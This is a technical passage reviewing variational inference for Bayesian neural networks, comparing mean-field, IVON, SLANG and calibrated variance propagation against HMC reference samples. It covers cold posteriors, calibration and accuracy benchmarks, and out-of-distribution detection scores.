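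The methods ranked differently on calibration. Single networks had the worst ECE on all three data sets, and the other methods were close together. On CIFAR-10, mean-field and the deep ensemble were the best calibrated, while HMC's confidence was lower than its accuracy. Mean-field also did particularly well on CIFAR-100. Its predictions were more confident than HMC's, which made them a worse match to the HMC reference but brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

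Individual HMC samples are worse classifiers than ordinary trained networks, and many are overconfident. For some test images, a chain moves between samples that give the true class a probability near 1 and others that give it almost 0. Averaging hundreds of such samples gives accurate predictions. This may explain much of the mean-field result, because a Gaussian around one trained solution is unlikely to include networks whose predictions differ so much.

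### The 2021 competition

A competition at NeurIPS 2021 ranked methods by closeness to HMC instead of accuracy. For the image collections CIFAR-10 and MedMNIST, the latter made up of medical images, the scores were again agreement and total variation. For regression data from the UCI repository, the score was the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two one-dimensional Gaussians, this distance is the square root of the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the means are equal and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.9, the distance is 0.1.

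An early version of IVON won the competition using a mixture of several Gaussians, with the network's weights independent in each. Shen and colleagues report the scores of the top three entries and of a later run with the final version of IVON.

| Entry | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST total variation | UCI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVON mixture (first) | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
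| Multi-SWAG (second) | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Sequential anchored ensemble (third) | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |
| IVON mixture, final version | 78.2% | 0.204 | 89.1% | 0.097 | 0.075 |

The margins on images were small. The winner led by 0.9 percentage points of agreement on CIFAR-10 and came second on MedMNIST. Its clearest advantage was on the regression data, where its distance was 19% lower than the next-best entry's. The final version of IVON beats both rivals on all five scores.

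All three leading entries average over several solutions, so the result is compatible with Izmailov and colleagues' tests, in which a single mean-field Gaussian performed poorly. Although a mixture hardly improves the ELBO, mixtures of simple Gaussians predicted as well as the best alternatives here, or better. The 78.7% agreement is not comparable with the 88.8% that Izmailov and colleagues found for a single mean-field fit, because agreement depends on the network and the test data.

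Comparing an approximation with a sampled posterior measures how closely the two match, which test scores can miss. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, compared ten inference methods and found that common scores such as log-loss can be misleading. Methods designed to capture the posterior's structure did not necessarily approximate it better.

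### Mean-field intervals that cover better than HMC's

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared mean-field fits with HMC on 500 noisy training points from the curve sin(10x)x². They tried one hidden layer of 20, 200, 1,000 or 2,000 units, and one to six layers of 20 units, with both ReLU and sigmoid activations. They measured prediction error and the coverage of the 95% intervals. The published version, *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, also includes heavy-tailed Student-t priors, which made no systematic difference.

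With one hidden layer, HMC had lower error than mean-field at every width and with either activation. But its intervals for the underlying curve were too narrow, and mean-field had better coverage in every case except a sigmoid network with 2,000 units and Student-t priors. Mean-field sigmoid networks with 1,000 or 2,000 units reverted to the prior regardless of the data, as the theorem on wide networks predicts. This did not happen with ReLU networks, which Sheinkman and Wade consider a good balance of error, coverage and computing time. Training the smallest ReLU network once with HMC took the same time as 35 mean-field runs.

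Adding layers generally helped the mean-field ReLU networks on both measures, although one five-layer network with Student-t priors did much worse. HMC with ReLU got worse with depth. A harder test used the middle of the input range for training and the outer parts for testing. HMC's coverage in that test fell almost to zero in some cases.

If HMC had sampled the exact posterior, these results would mean that the exact posterior is overconfident on this problem. Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the chains may have mixed poorly, meaning that they did not move freely between the posterior's peaks. Each chain had 1,000 warm-up iterations followed by 1,000 to 4,000 samples. Poor mixing would explain why HMC got worse with depth, but one of their tests counts against this explanation for the smallest network. Averaging HMC runs from ten random starting points barely changed the error or the coverage.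 If each chain had been stuck around a different function, averaging would have widened the intervals. The same procedure did improve the error and coverage of mean-field fits.

The prior on the noise may also contribute to HMC's overconfidence. Sheinkman and Wade give the noise level a half-normal prior with parameter 0.001, while the noise in the data has parameter 0.25. In the first version of the paper, such parameters appear to be standard deviations. If so, the prior density at the true noise level is e^(−31,250) times its peak value, and for 500 points with a residual standard deviation of 0.25, the most probable noise level is about 0.07. In a linear model with plenty of data, the uncertainty about the curve is proportional to the noise level, so 95% intervals would be less than a third of the right width and contain the truth about 43% of the time. The notation in the published version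 suggests variances instead, which would make the most probable noise level 0.43, compared with a true value of 0.5, and the coverage about 91%. The prior may therefore explain much or little of the overconfidence, depending on which reading is right.

Mean-field uses the same prior, but if it makes these networks too uncertain near the training data, as it does in linear regression, the extra width would offset a posterior that is too narrow. Its good coverage would then come from its error in approximating the posterior. Sheinkman and Wade did not measure how far the mean-field predictions were from the sampled ones, so their results support mean-field ReLU networks as a practical tool on this problem but don't show that they approximate the posterior well.

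### Cheaper reference samples

Recent samplers need less computation to produce a reference posterior. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts several chains from trained networks and samples by moving the weights at constant speed. The gradient changes only their direction, and random turns keep the path from repeating itself. The method was up to ten times faster than the No-U-Turn Sampler, the self-tuning form of HMC that Sheinkman and Wade used, and its predictions were at least as good.

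Standard microcanonical Langevin dynamics needs the gradient over all the data at each step. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) use minibatch gradients instead, and the noise in these gradients also replaces the sampler's random turns. They prove that in continuous time the sampler still targets the right distribution if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Minibatch noise usually varies with direction, so they divide each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its noise.

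They tested the bias on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers, measuring the squared error in the average of θ² relative to the variance of θ². On one target, the bias was 0.003 with equal noise in all directions but 0.50 with correlated noise. Rescaling reduced the bias under correlated noise to 0.055, while the full-data sampler's bias was 0.0001. The rescaling ignores correlations in the noise because estimating them would take too much computation in a large network.

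These minibatch samplers may be accurate enough for prediction, but a reference must be more accurate, because a slight disagreement between a mean-field fit and a sampler could come from the sampler's own bias. The full-data HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues promised to release therefore remain valuable, and later methods can be compared with them without repeating the run.

### Cold posteriors

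Closeness to the posterior is a sensible goal only if the posterior predicts well. Wenzel and Roth (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, questioned this. They sampled from the posteriors of common networks and found that the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single ordinary network. Predictions improved significantly when they sampled from a "cold" posterior instead:

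p_T(w | D) ∝ [ p(D | w) p(w) ]^(1/T), with temperature T below 1

At T = 0.1, every training example counts ten times. Cooling also sharpens the prior, so a Gaussian prior with variance v becomes one with variance Tv. Strictly, tempering raises only the likelihood to the power 1/T, but many papers use "tempering" and "cooling" interchangeably. In IVON, setting λ to N/T and leaving the weight decay unchanged cools both the likelihood and the prior.

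Izmailov and colleagues traced much of the effect to data augmentation, the random cropping and mirroring of training images. They ran Wenzel and Roth's code on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, using either batch normalisation or a replacement that treats each image separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log-loss, T = 1 | Log-loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
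| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Per image | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it, regardless of the normalisation. A plausible reason is that the network trains on many versions of each image while the likelihood counts the image only once, so the ordinary posterior understates the amount of data. On IMDB, without augmentation, HMC had better accuracy and log-loss at T = 1 than at any other temperature tested, from 0.03 to 10. Cooling improved only the ECE, and only slightly.

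*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect not only with augmentation alone but also with curation alone and with the prior alone. Curation means selecting clear examples. Suppose a dataset includes an image only if five annotators independently choose the same label. If one annotator picks that label with probability p, all five pick it with probability p⁵, so a likelihood that uses p undercounts the evidence fivefold. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/T with T = 0.2 corrects this.

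Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the cold posterior effect can persist even when the likelihood handles data augmentation properly. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that heavy-tailed priors can reduce the effect, but concludes that a complete explanation is still missing. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only when the resulting posterior underfits. It also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior, so choosing the temperature is part of choosing the model.

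The distance to HMC at T = 1 therefore measures how well a method does inference for one particular model. With augmentation, a more accurate approximation to that model's posterior could predict worse than a cruder, narrower one. The HMC reference is also not the best predictor on heavily corrupted images, where Izmailov and colleagues found it less accurate than a single network.

### Cooling as a correction for independent weights

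The mean-field approximation can also create a cold-posterior effect even when the prior and likelihood are correct. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* analyses this in linear regression, where cooling leaves the fitted means unchanged and multiplies the fitted variances by the temperature T. In the earlier example with two correlated weights, the training inputs lie along (1, −1). At those inputs the true variance is 0.2 but independent weights give 0.38, so setting T to 0.2/0.38, or about 0.53, corrects it.

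The excess can be much larger with many weights. Suppose the prior precision is 1 and the data add a precision of 100 along one direction to which all the weights contribute equally. The true variance in that direction is 1/101, or about 0.01. With two weights, the fitted variance is 0.02 and the right temperature is about 0.5. With 1,024 weights, the data add only about 0.1 to the precision of each weight, so the fitted variance is 0.91, close to the prior's, and the right temperature is about 0.01.

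No single temperature is right for every input. In the two-weight example, the unfamiliar input (1, 1) would need a temperature of 10, because its true variance is 3.8 and the fitted variance is only 0.38. Cooling to 0.53 instead lowers the fitted variance to 0.2 and makes the overconfidence worse. The paper reports the same pattern on real regression data with 500 fixed features. Temperatures below 1 brought the predictions closest to the exact ones on ordinary test data, while unfamiliar data always required higher temperatures, often above 1.

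Experiments on image networks fit this account. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) varied the temperature from 1 down to 0.0000001 on MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10. They used no data augmentation, which should remove the most prominent cause of the cold posterior effect. Bayes by Backprop and IVON still performed markedly better at temperatures below 1. Methods that train a set of networks and push their weights apart were much less sensitive to temperature. Switching between Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors made little difference.

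Cheng and colleagues also found that the two mean-field methods generally performed worst even at their best temperatures. IVON's poor results may partly reflect its settings. They tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size, but not the initial curvature h₀, which strongly affects IVON's accuracy and calibration. If the ResNet-18 they used on CIFAR-10 kept its usual batch normalisation, that would also have hurt IVON's results. They chose settings by validation accuracy, which may not give the best log-loss or calibration. The sensitivity to temperature appeared in both mean-field methods and on all three data sets, so it is better supported than the ranking.

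## Benchmarks of accuracy and calibration on image and language networks

Reliable posterior samples exist for few networks, so researchers usually judge a variational method by its scores on held-out data. A low test log-loss means the predictions are close to the process that generated the data, but not necessarily that q is close to the posterior, because the posterior of a flawed model can predict badly.

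### A worse approximation with a better log-loss

Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, constructed a linear regression example where they could compute the exact posterior. They drew 100 points whose noise grows with the input, then fitted a straight line with a model that assumes constant noise. At an input of zero, the true noise is already 1.7 times what the model assumes. A Gaussian with independent weights came very close to the exact posterior. They then widened this Gaussian in steps. Each step moved it further from the posterior but improved the log-loss on 10,000 test points, because the extra spread in the weights made up for the model's underestimate of the noise.

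The widened Gaussian has the best log-loss, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the input affects the outcome. Its 95% interval for the slope, −0.29 to 1.99, includes zero, whereas the exact posterior's interval is 0.63 to 1.07.

The same problem can arise without deliberate widening. In a second example, with a straight line fitted to a curve, SWAG overestimated the posterior variance at all five learning rates tested, and its wider predictions covered the data better. Choosing the learning rate by test log-loss can therefore favour a worse approximation of the posterior. Deshpande and colleagues list the SLANG paper among those that compare approximations by test log-likelihood. For logistic regression, the SLANG paper also measured the KL divergence from the best Gaussian, but it had no such reference for neural networks.

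### SLANG on regression data and handwritten digits

Mishkin and colleagues compared SLANG with Bayes by Backprop and Monte Carlo dropout on eight UCI regression datasets. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, and SLANG used a single direction of correlation. Lower values are better for every measure in the table. Log-loss can be negative for a continuous outcome because it uses a probability density, which can exceed 1.

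| Data set | RMSE, Bayes by Backprop | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, SLANG | Log-loss, Bayes by Backprop | Log-loss, dropout | Log-loss, SLANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.43 | 2.97 | 3.21 | 2.66 | 2.46 | 2.58 |
| Concrete | 6.16 | 5.23 | 5.58 | 3.25 | 3.04 | 3.13 |
| Energy | 0.97 | 1.66 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.99 | 1.12 |
| Kin8nm | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −1.07 | −0.95 | −1.06 |
| Naval | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −4.61 | −3.80 | −4.76 |
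| Power | 4.21 | 4.02 | 4.16 | 2.86 | 2.80 | 2.84 |
| Wine | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Yacht | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.88 |

SLANG had a lower log-loss than Bayes by Backprop on five of the eight sets. Mishkin and colleagues also count seven sets on which SLANG had a lower RMSE (root-mean-square error), but the reported figures are equal on two of them. Dropout had a lower log-loss than SLANG on five sets, so the extra direction of correlation gave no general advantage over a much simpler method.

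On Yacht, SLANG had the smallest error but by far the worst log-loss, which suggests that its predictions had the wrong width. If every prediction were a Gaussian with the same standard deviation s, the log-loss would be

½ ln(2πs²) + RMSE²/(2s²)

The log-loss is lowest when s equals the RMSE. For SLANG's RMSE of 1.08, the minimum is 1.50. SLANG's log-loss of 1.88 corresponds to an s of about 2.35 or 0.65, so its predictions were probably either more than twice as wide as they should have been or about 40% too narrow. Bayes by Backprop's log-loss of 1.56 is close to its minimum of 1.54.

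On MNIST, Mishkin and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 units and varied the number of directions L.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 1.82% |
| SLANG, L = 1 | 2.00% |
| SLANG, L = 2 | 1.95% |
| SLANG, L = 4 | 1.81% |
| SLANG, L = 8 | 1.92% |
| SLANG, L = 16 | 1.77% |
| SLANG, L = 32 | 1.73% |

With one direction, SLANG made more errors on MNIST than Bayes by Backprop, which ignores correlations between weights. With 32 directions, it made nine fewer errors on 10,000 images. That difference is 0.09 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error of each rate, about 0.13 points. Mishkin and colleagues also took the Bayes by Backprop figure from the original paper instead of rerunning the method, and they warn that the set-ups may differ. The results therefore show that SLANG is competitive on MNIST, but not that modelling correlations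 reduces the error.

In other network tests, SLANG did not always converge to a minimum of the negative ELBO, but the test log-loss did not reveal this. Mishkin and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks cannot show how good an approximate posterior is for a deep network.

### IVON on ImageNet and GPT-2

These networks are tiny by current standards. On larger ones, variational methods were so often less accurate than ordinary training that many researchers thought good uncertainty required sacrificing accuracy. Shen and colleagues set out to refute this with IVON. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three optimisers, including stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which is usually a stronger baseline than AdamW for such networks.

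| Method | Accuracy | Log-loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

Every method made 200 passes through the data, which took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors. IVON was better than both baselines on all three scores, so better calibration did not reduce accuracy on this network. The lead over AdamW partly reflects a weak baseline, because Shen and colleagues left one of AdamW's constants at its default and say a larger value might have brought it closer to SGD. The lead over SGD is 0.8 percentage points, while SGD's runs varied by about 0.45.

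The size of the lead also depends on the settings. In a separate ImageNet experiment with 100 passes, IVON reached 75% and AdamW 74.7%. Shen and colleagues chose IVON's initial curvature h₀ for that experiment partly for another purpose. They also observe that longer training helps IVON more than SGD.

The language experiments used three GPT-2 models, trained from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens of web text and scored by perplexity, which is e raised to the average log-loss per token.

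| Model size | AdamW | IVON | Difference in log-loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 |
| 355 million weights | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 |
| 773 million weights | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 |

Variational training had not worked at this scale before. The improvement is small but did not shrink as the models grew. The comparison somewhat favours IVON, because Shen and colleagues tuned its settings with a grid search on a smaller model but took AdamW's from earlier work. IVON also took about a fifth longer on the two smaller models, and AdamW could have run for more steps in that time. These runs compared IVON only with AdamW, not with newer optimisers for language models.

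### Gains from training and gains from averaging

IVON can improve predictions even when the user discards the variances and keeps only the mean weights. Training minimises the average loss over random draws, and for small σ this is approximately

E_q[ℓ(w)] ≈ ℓ(m) + ½ Σ σᵢ² ℓ″ᵢ

where ℓ″ᵢ is the curvature of the loss in weight i. The second term favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Shen and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the improvement, since other methods that look for flat regions also improve test accuracy.

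Comparing the mean weights with the 64-sample average separates the two gains. The table shows log-loss for networks of different sizes. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Data and network | Weights | SGD | IVON, mean weights | IVON, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 26 million | 0.917 | 0.884 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 11 million | 1.083 | 1.284 | 0.912 |
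| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 1.173 | 1.168 | 1.113 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 11 million | 1.811 | 1.776 | 1.528 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 1.989 | 2.014 | 2.017 |

On ImageNet, about two thirds of the improvement over SGD comes from training. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network, the mean weights perform worse than SGD's, so the whole gain comes from averaging. On both small data sets, averaging helps the network with 11 million weights far more than the one with 0.27 million.

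Overconfidence probably explains this pattern. A large network can fit a small data set almost perfectly and become overconfident, and averaging lowers its confidence. On CIFAR-100, averaging cut the larger network's ECE from 0.152 to 0.021. The small network on TinyImageNet already had an ECE of 0.020 with its mean weights, and averaging raised it to 0.060. SGD was slightly better than IVON on that network in accuracy and log-loss too, although Shen and colleagues write that IVON improved every metric on every data set.

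Averaging also hurt a small recurrent network that classified IMDB film reviews. Its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.7% and its log-loss rose from 0.428 to 0.568, worse than SGD's 0.468. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, IVON had an ECE of only 0.03, but its accuracy was 68.54% in every run. This suggests the network gave every sentence the same answer, in which case its good calibration means little.

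Temperature scaling can also lower confidence, and it needs no extra passes through the network. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, applied it to the mean weights of Shen and colleagues' ImageNet networks. The ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.013, below the 0.022 that Shen and colleagues got by averaging 64 samples. The log-loss improved only to 0.88, so averaging is still slightly better on that measure. Shen and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to the networks trained with SGD or AdamW, so their ECE figures don't show that IVON is better calibrated than an ordinary network with temperature scaling.

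*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) compares AdamW and IVON on questions about audio recordings. On one set of questions, most of the improvement in log-loss came from training with IVON, and averaging samples added a smaller gain. The log-loss was 1.42 with AdamW, 1.09 with IVON's mean weights and 0.99 with an average of eight samples. Accuracy was about 67% in all three cases.

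Shen and colleagues also tested whether the variances can be used to predict performance on new data. They estimated how far the prediction for each training example would move if that example were left out, by multiplying the prediction's error by its variance. The loss at these shifted predictions closely followed the test loss during ImageNet training, whereas a similar estimate from AdamW fell almost to zero. However, they chose h₀ from three values partly to make this estimate accurate, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the variances are right.

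### What a prediction costs

*Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) found that training with IVON took 0.8% to 4.2% longer than with AdamW on networks that answer questions about images. The extra computation is much greater at prediction time, because averaging over 64 weight samples requires 64 passes through the network for every input.

Averaging predictions over only a few weight samples can give worse results than using the mean weights. On Shen and colleagues' ImageNet networks, Wieczorek and colleagues measured an accuracy of 77.2% with the mean weights, 76.4% with two samples and 76.9% with four. Each sampled network is less accurate than the mean network, and averaging so few of them doesn't make up the difference.

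Wieczorek and colleagues, one of whom also worked on IVON, propose to replace sampling with a calculation. Their method, calibrated variance propagation (CVP), passes a mean and a variance through the network for every activation. Suppose a unit receives inputs with means aᵢ and variances vᵢ, and its weights have means mᵢ and variances σᵢ². If all of these are independent, the weighted sum has

mean = Σ mᵢaᵢ

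variance = Σ [ (σᵢ² + mᵢ²)vᵢ + σᵢ²aᵢ² ]

CVP computes the mean and variance of the activation function's output as if this sum were Gaussian. For example, suppose a ReLU unit's sum has mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The unit outputs zero in the mean network. But the sum is positive 16% of the time, so the true average output is 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.26. An earlier method by Li and colleagues replaced the activation function with a straight line at the mean, which in this example gives zero for both the average output and its standard deviation.

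Normalisation layers divide the activations by their spread across units. CVP first adds the activations' average variance to the squared spread. If the squared spread is 1 and the average variance is 0.5, it divides by the square root of 1.5, about 1.22, instead of 1, so uncertainty shrinks the signal. In transformers, CVP uses only the means to compute the attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input influences the others. At the end, CVP draws many logits from the resulting Gaussian and averages the probabilities. This takes almost no time because it involves only the last step.

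Errors build up over many layers, mainly because CVP ignores correlations between activations. Wieczorek and colleagues therefore multiply the variances at key layers by constants that they fit on held-out data. The constant for the logits was above 100 in one model and below 0.1 in another, so the uncorrected variances can be much too small or much too large. The final uncertainty depends on this correction as well as on q.

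The table compares the methods on the ImageNet networks and on a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Time is relative to one sampled pass. Coverage is the largest share of images the network can classify with an error rate of at most 1%.

| Data and method | Time | Accuracy | Log-loss | ECE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mean weights | 1.0 | 77.2% | 0.89 | 0.035 | 23.7% |
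| ImageNet, mean with temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2% | 0.88 | 0.013 | 23.5% |
| ImageNet, four samples | 4.0 | 76.9% | 0.89 | 0.016 | 23.0% |
| ImageNet, CVP | 2.9 | 77.5% | 0.86 | 0.014 | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-100, mean weights | 0.9 | 87.2% | 0.49 | 0.046 | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100, mean with temperature scaling | 0.9 | 87.2% | 0.47 | 0.028 | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100, four samples | 4.0 | 87.5% | 0.46 | 0.020 | 56.0% |
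| CIFAR-100, CVP | 2.6 | 88.1% | 0.42 | 0.019 | 56.9% |

On ImageNet, CVP about matches the accuracy and log-loss that Shen and colleagues reported for 64 samples, with less than a twentieth of the computation, but its coverage is no better than that of the mean weights. CVP helped more on ViLT, a network that answers questions about images, where it raised coverage from 13.3% to 17.4%. Four samples gave lower coverage (15.7%) but a better ECE than CVP (0.021 against 0.037).

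CVP roughly doubles the memory needed for a prediction, and Wieczorek and colleagues have not tested it on models that generate text. Their results also provide little evidence about the Bayesian posterior. For the CIFAR-100 network, they set IVON's λ to 5 million, about 100 times the number of training images, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.01.

### Combining several training runs

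A deep ensemble does not require many samples at prediction time, but it needs several training runs. Shen and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, using an ensemble of five networks trained with SGD. They also combined five IVON runs into a mixture of Gaussians.

| Method | Training runs | Accuracy | Log-loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
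| Bayes by Backprop | 1 | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 1 | 92.5% | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| IVON | 1 | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON runs combined | 5 | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

IVON was the best method with a single training run, though dropout equalled its ECE. The ensemble was more accurate and had a lower log-loss. It also needs only five passes per prediction instead of 64, so it uses less total compute if a system makes enough predictions to offset the extra training.

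The five combined IVON runs have the best accuracy and log-loss, but their ECE is more than three times that of a single run, probably because the combination is underconfident. Networks from different runs disagree on some images, so averaging their predictions lowers the confidence while the accuracy rises. A single IVON run was already well calibrated, so this makes the calibration worse. If this explanation is right, a temperature below 1 would correct most of the calibration error.

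Seligmann, Becker and colleagues found the same pattern in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) using a signed version of ECE. It leaves out the absolute value in the usual formula, so a positive score means underconfidence and a negative one overconfidence. Ensembles almost always reduced overconfidence, but they tended to become underconfident when the individual models were already fairly well calibrated.

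### Data that differ from the training set

Seligmann and colleagues wanted a harder test than CIFAR-10, so they used six data sets from WILDS, a collection whose test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. The test sets include wildlife photos from new camera locations, satellite images from later years, cell images from new laboratory batches and reviews by new customers. The networks started from pretrained weights on five of the six data sets.

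An earlier version of IVON was better calibrated than Bayes by Backprop on the wildlife photos, but barely better calibrated than an ordinary network on the satellite images of land use. On the cell images, it and most other variational methods were much less accurate than the remaining methods. It did so badly at estimating wealth from satellite images that Seligmann and colleagues left it out of their chart.

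Bayes by Backprop was surprisingly accurate on text. Applied only to the last layer of a pretrained transformer, it was among the most accurate methods for both detecting toxic comments and predicting review scores. But its calibration was no better than an ordinary network's, and on the reviews it was clearly more overconfident. The early version of IVON was significantly less accurate on these tasks, which Seligmann and colleagues took as a sign that natural gradients suit such transformers poorly. The GPT-2 results a year later suggest that this is not a general rule. The 2024 version of IVON includes a tuned initial curvature and limits on the step size for transformers, which may explain the difference.

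Ensembles were more accurate than single models on all the image classification tasks but gave no benefit on the text tasks. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that ensemble members that start from the same pretrained weights all end up near the same peak of the posterior. Both text tasks used the same architecture, DistilBERT, so the result may not hold for other architectures.

Seligmann and colleagues also measured how close each method came to the posterior on CIFAR-10, using the HMC samples from Izmailov and colleagues as the reference. Combined runs of the early IVON had the smallest total variation from HMC, on both the ordinary test images and images with every level of added noise, blur and other corruption. Even a single run was closer to HMC than a deep ensemble was. In Izmailov and colleagues' own test, a mean-field fit was further from HMC than the ensemble was, so the way the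 independent Gaussians are trained seems to matter as well as the assumption of independence. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that critics doubt these HMC samples represent the posterior well, because different chains often disagree.

A method that closely matches HMC on damaged images is not necessarily accurate on them. Shen and colleagues tested the final version of IVON on the same kind of images and found that it performed best when the damage was light, but that SWAG was notably better when the damage was severe.

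A recent test outside the range of the training data was less favourable to IVON. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that IVON failed on 14 of 20 random seeds after a search over 128 settings, while DMA produced a bounded posterior every time. On the one seed for which the paper gives both scores, IVON had the better log-loss (−0.40, against 0.54 for DMA).

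The search covered the learning rate, β₂ and weight decay, but not h₀, which strongly affected IVON's accuracy and calibration in Shen and colleagues' tests. The best configuration used a β₂ of 0.9999, the largest value tried but still below the roughly 0.99999 that Shen and colleagues recommend. The failures therefore show how fragile IVON can be with such settings, but not how often it would fail with the recommended ones.

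## Tests of whether the uncertainty flags unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigns every image to one of ten classes, even a photo of a house number, which belongs to none of them. Ideally the network would be less certain about such an image, so that a program could set it aside for a person to check. To test this, researchers mix CIFAR-10 test images with out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which come from another collection, and measure how well the network's uncertainty separates the two groups.

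### Scores and measures

The simplest uncertainty score is top-class confidence, the largest class probability after averaging over the weight samples. A low value flags an image as possibly unfamiliar. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and mutual information is the part of that entropy that comes from disagreement between the weight samples. The table gives all three scores for an example with two weight samples and two classes.

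| Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Top-class confidence | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 |

Only mutual information distinguishes the first two rows, which correspond to the earlier smudged digit and unfamiliar handwriting. But if all the weight samples classify an unfamiliar image in the same way, as in the last row, none of the scores, including mutual information, will detect it.

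With more than two classes, confidence (the highest class probability) and entropy can also rank predictions differently. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 0.69, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95. The first prediction is therefore more uncertain when measured by confidence but less uncertain when measured by entropy.

The AUROC compares random pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images, so it needs no threshold, but a user of the detector has to choose one. The false-positive rate at 95% is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

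### Variational networks on CIFAR-10

Shen and colleagues ran this test on their small CIFAR-10 networks. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and Flowers102, which contains images of 102 kinds of flower.

| Method | AUROC, SVHN | False-positive rate, SVHN | AUROC, Flowers102 | False-positive rate, Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.867 | 20.7% | 0.863 | 22.1% |
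| Bayes by Backprop | 0.870 | 24.5% | 0.882 | 22.2% |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.869 | 19.8% | 0.869 | 20.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.880 | 20.7% | 0.878 | 20.3% |
| SWAG | 0.889 | 19.8% | 0.893 | 19.5% |
| VOGN | 0.893 | 17.2% | 0.890 | 18.1% |
| IVON | 0.892 | 17.4% | 0.890 | 17.8% |

IVON ranks a familiar image as more uncertain than a house number in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 13.3% for SGD. That is a modest improvement, and VOGN and SWAG do about as well. Bayes by Backprop barely improves on SGD's AUROC for house numbers and has a higher false-positive rate than SGD. It uses independent Gaussians, as IVON and VOGN do, so its weaker results must come from training.

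Suppose a detector with a false-positive rate of 17.4% screens 10,000 images, 100 of which are house numbers. It flags 83 of the house numbers for checking and misses 17. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, so about six in seven flagged images are false alarms.

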